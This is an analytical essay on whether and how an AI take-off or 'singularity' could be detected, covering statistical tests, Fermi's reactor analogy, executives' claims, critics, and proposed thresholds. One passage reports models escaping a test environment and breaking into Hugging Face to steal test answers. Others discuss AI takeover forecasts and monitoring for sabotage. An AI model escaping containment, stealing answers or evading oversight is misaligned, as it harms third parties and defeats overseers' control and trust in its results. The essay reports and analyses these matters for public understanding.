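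It isn't obvious which row describes AI, and Li and colleagues say that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data. An employee who sees every small change to the training code is probably closer to the first row, while a customer who sees a new model every few months is closer to the third.

The paper presents these figures as illustrations of its mathematics, not as forecasts. The test leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes that improvements help with research immediately, and any fixed delay would remove the infinity from the model. The "time left" is best understood as the time until the formula must fail.

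Real observers would also know much less than the observer in the test. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that observers who didn't know the average wait at the start would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of improvements would work, because a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time would miss the weakest accelerations about 95% of the time. Observers can avoid this only by deciding in advance how weak an acceleration they are willing to overlook.

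The test also doesn't date the start of an acceleration. In the test, both kinds of progress begin at a known moment, and any acceleration is present from the first improvement. Someone looking for a take-off has to consider that steady progress might have begun to accelerate last month, last year or not at all. If it did, only the improvements since then are evidence of the new pace.

An observer who repeats the test after every improvement until it comes out positive runs a higher risk of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Repeated tests on a growing record share data, so the figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Continuous testing therefore needs a stricter threshold, which means it takes longer to detect a real turning point.

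### Forecasts that stay vague to the end

As the date approaches, the forecast becomes more precise in absolute terms but not relative to the time left. If progress comes in doublings, the time left at the start averages 19 months, and 90% of cases fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months. After nine doublings, the average is 1.7 months and the range is 0.85 to 2.8 months. In both cases, the top of the range is about 3.3 times the bottom.

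A turning point is harder to locate because each doubling speeds up every later doubling by the same factor, so what follows the ninth doubling is a faster copy of what followed the start, with the same pattern of random variation. Li and colleagues prove that this holds at every moment, even for a forecaster who knows all the model's parameters.

Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the formula reaches infinity. It has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the doubling time is 4.5 months on the first day, so the government would already be late. Li and colleagues suggest that plans based on this model should depend on the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

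Chance matters much less if progress comes in small steps, because good and bad luck average out. With 1% improvements, the 90% range at the start is only 15.5 to 17.9 months. Uncertainty about r is more serious, because a loop with r barely above 1 takes a very long time to run away.

Li and colleagues show that their probability distribution for r, described earlier, gives the wait an unusually long tail. If r exceeds 1, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7/t for large t. Doubling the period therefore only halves the chance, from about 7% for ten years to 3.6% for twenty and 1.8% for forty.

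The average wait is infinite, even though the formula reaches infinity after a finite time in every case. Waits of ten to twenty years add about six months to the average. Waits of twenty to forty years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add another six months, as do waits of forty to eighty years and every later doubling. A forecaster who holds these beliefs can give a median date but not a meaningful average one.

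Better data on r could shorten the tail, but no data can remove the randomness in future waits. The cases in the tail are also the hardest to recognise, because their growth is closest to an ordinary exponential.

### What outsiders see, and when

Most people who want to date a take-off do not work at an AI company. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Mandatory reporting rules either don't cover internal use adequately or don't specify which figures companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and differ between companies.

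If the public learns about new systems after a constant delay, the gap between the best internal system and the best publicly known one widens as growth speeds up. Suppose the delay is three months. If capability doubles every 4.5 months, the best internal system is about 1.6 times as capable as the best publicly known one. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable, and if capability doubles every week, about 8,000 times.

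A three-month delay would also change the results of the observer's test. With 1% improvements, an outsider would decide with about seven of the ten remaining months left. With doublings, the outsider would typically decide after the formula had reached infinity.

The changes outsiders see also may not be improvements. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. OpenAI sorts them into 372 families of related results, so the number of discoveries could be about half the number of manuscripts. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use the release to show how far real records are from their test, in which every improvement is genuine and has an exact date. The release also records progress in mathematics, which speeds up AI research only if somebody can use it there.

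The wider economy would react later still. Chan and colleagues say that even AI that surpassed people generally might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for new materials and regulatory approval would still take time. The date may remain unclear even in hindsight, as it has for the Industrial Revolution.

### A threshold that physicists found in advance

Some turning points are easier to predict. In the autumn of 1942, a group led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago by stacking graphite blocks and uranium lumps one layer at a time. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out, but above a critical size the reaction sustains itself.

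Let k be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If k is below 1, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and it has no limit when k reaches 1. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so the builders could measure this multiplication while the pile was still too small to run.

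*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports that Fermi's group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile every night and measured its radioactivity the next morning. The activity rises toward infinity as the pile approaches the critical size, so a chart of it is hard to extrapolate. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the group instead plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the foil's activity. This number falls to zero at the critical size, which can therefore be estimated by extending the line to the axis.

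The table gives some of Fermi's readings. The last column shows where a straight line through each reading and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius² ÷ activity | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 23 | 119 | 294 | 47.5 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 | 48.3 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 52.8 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

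Fermi drew a curve through the readings and put the critical point at about the 56th layer. Straight-line extrapolations predict the critical point too early, which is the safer error, and they become more accurate as the pile grows. With 45 layers built, the straight-line prediction was off by only about three layers.

The group stopped after the 57th layer. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson took measurements that evening and were certain the pile would sustain a reaction once the control rods were out. They had agreed not to start without Fermi, so they locked the rods and went home. The pile first ran the next day, 2 December 1942.

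Predictions from theory alone had been much less accurate. The pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the materials' reproduction factors by about 0.003 or 0.004. An error that small matters a great deal near the threshold, much as a small error in r does for AI. The group found the critical layer by repeatedly measuring the pile as they built it.

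Watching for a sudden jump would not have worked either, because the pile looked very much the same just past the threshold as just before it. A small share of the neutrons appear only after a delay, which slows the whole reaction. With all the neutron-absorbing strips removed, k was only about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled about once a minute. With one of the strips a centimetre from its critical position, doubling took about four hours.

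### What AI would need for a similar forecast

Fermi had a fixed measure and a law he knew in advance, but AI researchers have neither. They replace their tests as models outgrow them, and METR's trend line became steeper when METR changed its tasks. They also don't know the equation for the feedback loop, or whether that equation will stay the same as AI takes over more kinds of work.

A rough counterpart to Fermi's method is possible in theory. Suppose each unit of progress leads, through better AI researchers, to a further fraction g of a unit. Below the threshold of g = 1, this loop multiplies the effect of human effort and new chips by 1/(1 − g), the same formula as in the pile. At a g of 0.5, progress is twice what it would be without the loop, and at 0.9 it is ten times. A company that measured this multiple for each new model could plot the inverse and see whether it was approaching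 zero.

It is hard to know how much progress a company would have made without AI, and staff surveys don't establish this. The company could learn more by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without its newest model, while giving every team the same number of chips. It would have to follow the projects long enough to see whether the results improved the next model, since faster coding alone might not improve it.

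The company would also need to track the parts of the loop separately. Tadepalli calls for better data on the efficiency of leading models, measured by how much less computing a new model needs to match an old one on the same tasks. To estimate r, Chan and colleagues would need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. They also propose that companies report the pace of progress and the share of research contributions that come from AI, to help detect the start of an explosion. Ord proposes that companies report how long each round of improvement takes, especially the main training and the later training on problems with checkable answers.

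Fermi's group could also stop whenever they liked. Neutron-absorbing strips kept the pile below the threshold during construction, and the builders took them out once a day to see how close the pile was. A company could do the equivalent by keeping each new model out of its own research until it had measured the effect of the last one, but competitors who didn't wait would gain ground.

Fermi's report lists a dozen readings before the critical layer. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, so a company that took one reading per model might get four a year. If g rose from 0.5 to 1 within a year, the company would have about four points to draw its line through.

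## Has the singularity begun, and by what test?

Several heads of AI companies have said, without waiting for such measurements, that the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, posted much the same on X that month. The claim could mean that change has become very fast, that AI has reached human level, that AI now improves itself without people, or that nobody can predict what comes next. Each meaning would need different evidence.

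### What the company heads claimed

Altman's fullest statement is his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Taken literally, being past an event horizon would mean that nobody can see what lies ahead, yet Altman expected AI that finds new insights in 2026 and robots that work in the physical world in 2027. He also wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although the curve is smooth. That is a good argument against looking for a point where progress suddenly speeds up, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the take-off has started.

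Altman was more careful about self-improvement. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman described only a "larval version" of it, which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. The main claim of Altman's essay is about fast change, and he does not claim that AI already improves itself without human involvement.

The podcast remark is vaguer. In Revista Mercado's *Un especialista cuestionó la idea de que la IA ya esté en* (2026), the technology executive Franco Scapin observes that Altman made it in an hour-long interview, while explaining why he wants to stay at OpenAI, and not as a formal announcement. According to Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן*, Altman also said that AI would automate 30% to 40% of human tasks and bring the biggest economic change since the Industrial Revolution. This is again a claim about fast change, most of it in the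 future. A system that could do 40% of human tasks would fall well short of the stricter definitions of AGI.

Musk had already made the claim in January, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Shivam reproduces a post from 22 July that contains only the words "We are in the Singularity" and a link. In a post that Srugim places a few days after Altman's podcast, Musk justified the claim by saying that AI is already superhuman in many areas. He also pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

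These are claims about ability, so AGI is the closest of the four definitions. But being superhuman at many things is a weaker standard than AGI, because a system can outperform everyone at many tasks and still fail at many more. Pocket calculators, for instance, have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on 20 May 2026 that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal, which puts the singularity itself in the future. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. He later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. His two statements are compatible, because AGI doesn't guarantee a singularity.

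By the autumn, the public statements were more about AI helping to build better AI. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later Sundar Pichai, who heads Google's parent company, said AI was already speeding up its training and releases, according to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist. Both men described people as part of the process.

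Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the clearest negative answer. In a 30 November essay, he wrote that today's AI cannot build its successor without human involvement but may be able to in the near future. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

Two days earlier, the education writer Stefan Bauschard had argued in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) that the singularity was under way. He defines it as a loop in which AI produces new knowledge and people or machines use some of it to build better AI. His main evidence is a week of announcements in late November, including a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He also cites other results from the autumn, including six papers by a team of Google's AI agents, though he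 says nobody outside Google had checked the papers.

One of his examples has survived checking by independent mathematicians and also concerns the basic arithmetic of AI. In October, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with matrix size, is at most 9/4. The previous record was about 2.37. If the side of a very large matrix doubles, the work rises about 4.8-fold at the new exponent and 5.2-fold at the old one. But earlier record-holding methods were useless in practice because their overheads outweighed the savings at any size that computers handle. The new result would contribute to the loop only if someone turned it into a method that is faster at the sizes AI systems use.

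### What their critics answered

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that he doesn't believe the threshold has been crossed and doesn't think Altman believes it either. He pointed to Altman's remark, a few weeks earlier, that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If Altman expects AI to do part of the research in twenty months, he can hardly think it does all of it now. Russell's point is close to decisive if the test is a closed loop, but it doesn't rebut the weaker claim that change has become very fast.

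Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, rejected that weaker definition too: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Forbes figures reported by Shivam show how rapid progress can look like the start of a singularity without leading to one. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model and 73 days to the one after. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, the company would have released infinitely many models within about seven more weeks. Instead, the gap averaged roughly 60 days during 2026, much as one would expect from Ord's minimum cycle time. Release dates are also a poor measure of progress, since companies decide for commercial reasons what counts as a new model.

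Marcus complained that none of the company heads had defined the term, and that as far as he knew nobody else had asked them to. He then went through the definitions he could find. If the singularity means that technology has escaped human control, he argued, it hasn't begun, because people can still switch AI off. He blames greed for their not doing so. If it means merging with machines, as Kurzweil has described it, he said that hasn't happened either. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, it requires something well beyond AGI, which Marcus doesn't think AI has reached. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

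He is right to take the definitions one at a time, and he seems right on most of them. His point about the off switch is less reassuring than he suggests. If companies won't use the switch because their competitors would gain, having it gives them only limited control. He also cites employers who cut jobs because of AI and then quietly hired people again, but that is evidence about offices, and change could be slow there while it is fast inside an AI laboratory.

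In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, answered the argument from hacking by calling the incident "incompetence on both sides". He told Live Science that he and his colleagues had built a system for Britain's National Health Service in which people work on confidential data behind double firewalls, and that Britain's financial regulator had run trading programs in a safe enclosure for years. He thought OpenAI had too little expertise in networks.

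The attackers were more persistent than his account suggests. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days, and the attackers changed tactics whenever a route was blocked. But even a very capable attack is not evidence of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. The author James Barrat, the only expert in Business Insider's round of comments who sided with Altman, cited the breach as a sign that AI had already "slipped from our control". The incident therefore bears on control, which is a separate threshold from self-improvement.

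Crowcroft conceded that AI is slowly taking over the work of improving AI. He didn't consider this new, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so for as long as compilers have existed.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney add that today's models don't learn while they work. Even a model that broke into outside systems during a test was unchanged afterwards. This is true, and it means that a single program isn't making itself smarter as it runs. But self-improvement could still happen from one model to the next, if a company uses each model to help train its successor.

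The philosopher Nick Bostrom also considered continual learning the main thing missing. He compared today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", and saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. But he thought people might be unable to tell when they cross into the singularity, just as someone falling into a large black hole would not notice passing the event horizon, even though they could no longer get back out.

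The comparison fits because the position of an event horizon depends partly on what will fall into the hole later, so no measurement at one place and time can find it. In the same way, past growth doesn't show whether a speed-up will sustain itself. But if Bostrom is right, Altman and Musk have no way of knowing that they have crossed the horizon. The neuroscientist Anil Seth observes, as Altman had in his essay, that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point. Seth, however, concludes from this that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight.

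### Agreeing on the test and not on the verdict

People who agree on a test for the singularity can still disagree about whether it has begun. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), van Rooyen put the question to two South African experts, Sidley and Rosman. Both judged by whether AI improves itself, but they reached different verdicts.

Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that "recursive self-improvement" covers both AI that helps human researchers and AI that replaces them. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense has been happening for years, but almost everybody quoted here would say that it has not begun in the second.

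Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls the two readings weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak if a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron or railways carried the rails for more railways. Recursion is strong if a technology plans and builds its own successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. The essay accepts METR's study of Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but finds almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and people probably did most of the specifying.

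In an experiment that illustrates the difference, Anthropic gave teams of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety research. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed 23%. But people had chosen the problem and written the rules for scoring it. Anthropic concluded that its models were still much worse at choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

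The distinction is useful, but weak recursion can become strong in small steps. If AI takes over a few more decisions with every model, people could disagree for years about which model was the first to build its successor. The early history of iron doesn't show that weak recursion is harmless, because iron never took over the smith's job. According to the essay, weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anything seen so far.

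### Five tests that somebody could check

Some tests are more definite than the word "singularity". The table lists five, with readings from late 2026.

| Test | What it would detect | Singularity it bears on | Who measures it | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's progress doubles in speed, with AI a substantial cause | The loop is getting stronger | AI | Anthropic, with one outside review by METR | About 1.9 times the earlier pace in October. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November because of models it expects to build |
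| OpenAI has an automated AI researcher (target: March 2028) | AI can carry out whole research projects | AI | OpenAI | OpenAI has not claimed it. Agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks on their own in October |
| An AI builds its successor with no human involvement | The loop has closed | AI | The AI companies | It has not happened, as far as is publicly known |
| The AI Futures Project's automated coder | AI can do all the programming at a leading AI company | AI | Forecasters, using the companies' figures | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, under human direction |
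| World output grows far faster than it ever has | The whole economy has taken off | Broad | National statistical offices and international bodies | About 3% a year |

#### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's test is the most carefully worded of the five. It comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to its models' abilities. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the threshold is a pace at which one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline. Anthropic has to compare its pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with its fastest long stretch of progress without such help. The second comparison guards against an unusually slow baseline.

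The test also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing, and that the trend seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. Without the last requirement, passing the test would be little evidence of a take-off. The Epoch index sped up by about 90% in 2024, an increase that was explained without a feedback loop.

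Estimates of the acceleration have been close to the threshold for months. In August, Anthropic put it at less than twofold. METR, which saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR had written, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

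Anthropic's own statements changed within two weeks:

- On 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the event.
- On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.
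- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

The last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. Acting on expectations makes sense because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already months old. But outsiders can't examine an expectation the way they can examine a measurement.

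It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI caused. If METR's tentative estimate of AI's share, 80%, applies to the 0.9 increase behind the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's AI assistants also run on chips, and *Iron Makes Iron* points out that METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, while companies have enormously expanded the compute they use to run models. When a company buys more chips to run more AI researchers, it is hard to say whether AI or spending caused the result, and the policy treats the two differently.

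#### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. The goal has a date but no success rate, list of projects or limit on human help. Altman's "significant fraction" of the research is no more precise. OpenAI could announce success in 2028 with a system that does 40% of its research, and a critic could call the same system a failure. The claim would be far easier to check if OpenAI published the research problems and the pass mark beforehand.

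In November, OpenAI rated its newest Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale, according to The Random Archivist. The rating shows that the company takes the ability seriously, but not how far the model is from doing research without supervision.

#### A successor built without people

The strictest test is whether an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of this at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. These are one person's estimates, but unlike most singularity forecasts, they concern an event that either happens or doesn't.

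Companies may choose to prevent Clark's event. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, if and when that becomes technically possible. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company was considering policy changes that would keep people in charge. If every leading company kept people in charge, Clark's event would never occur, even if AI had long been capable of it. Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater. So if the event hasn't occurred, AI may be unable to build its successor, or companies may not have allowed it to.

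In its study, METR found some signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger part in Anthropic's research. But in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

#### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. One of the earliest is the automated coder, an AI that would do all the programming at a leading AI company, while people could still choose the experiments and judge the results. The group moved its forecasts earlier after METR published its assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the change, but he sees a little under a 50% chance that a later milestone, an AI that automates all AI research, will arrive in 2027, which is lower than the project's estimate.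 He also asks people who discuss timelines to say which milestone they mean, since two forecasts that seem to conflict may concern different ones.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that an automated coder is near. Claude's share of the code at Anthropic can rise from 90% to 99% while the last 1% still requires the company's best programmers. In the three months to September, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 average, but the company was progressing only about twice as fast. An automated coder might therefore not speed up research much.

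#### World output

The economic test is the only one of the five that bears on the broad singularity. The writer James Pethokoukis, in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?* (2026), defines the singularity as a period of economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year would be one way to make this definition precise.

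To count as a take-off, fast growth would have to last for several years and continue after any rebound from a downturn. In 2021, for example, world output rose by about 6%, roughly twice its usual rate, because economies were recovering from the pandemic. Growth would also take a while to reach the threshold. If the growth rate started at 3% and doubled every year, it would pass 20% in the third year, and statisticians would publish reliable figures some months after that.

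The AI companies can't decide the outcome of this test, which is its main advantage. But it would miss an AI singularity that stayed inside the laboratories, and it would also detect a broad singularity that had nothing to do with AI.

#### What the five tests leave out

None of these tests covers lost predictability. A rough test would be whether careful forecasts fail more often than they used to. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was about two times, but its range begins at 1.3, so Greenblatt may have been only slightly wrong. Forecasters have also misjudged technology in every decade.

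There is no agreed test for loss of control either, though there is now at least one forecast of it. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems could possibly take over within six to twelve months at the current pace, and he called for a pause. Such a forecast can visibly fail, as von Foerster's did, but waiting for a takeover to confirm it would be dangerous.

### What depends on the word

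Whether the singularity has begun matters in practice because companies and governments are beginning to attach consequences to narrower versions of the claim. Once Anthropic meets its threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development inside the company, watch both staff and AI systems for signs of sabotage, and test systematically whether its models have dangerous aims. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research starts to outpace the institutions that track it. To act on that request, a government would need to know what to measure.

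Anthropic already bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a reactor. In the model by Li and colleagues, a fixed delay of any length removes the finite-time singularity, although growth can still become extremely fast. A practical advantage of the rule is that it would apply to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone declares that self-improvement has begun. Somebody would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and small improvements to an existing model might not be covered.

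The companies have reasons both to claim and to deny that the singularity has begun. A company that is about to sell shares gains if investors believe that its AI is speeding up its own development, but loses if regulators believe it or if the company's own policy then requires expensive precautions. If the term is vague, the company can tell investors that the singularity has begun and regulators that nothing has changed, and neither statement would be false. A critic can likewise always choose a stricter definition that AI has not met.

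Written thresholds narrow this freedom, but the companies hold most of the data needed to apply them. ETV Bharat notes that the public has learned about AI and its risks mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. In May, METR, an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI automates all of it. METR could make this judgment because Anthropic had given it access, and in the later assessment Anthropic also decided which evidence METR could publish.

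The material that METR could not share included forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic based its announcement of 10 November on this kind of evidence. Zinner points out that the company named no particular models in its filing and gave no size or date for the acceleration it expects. Without these details, outsiders will have trouble telling later whether the expectation was correct.
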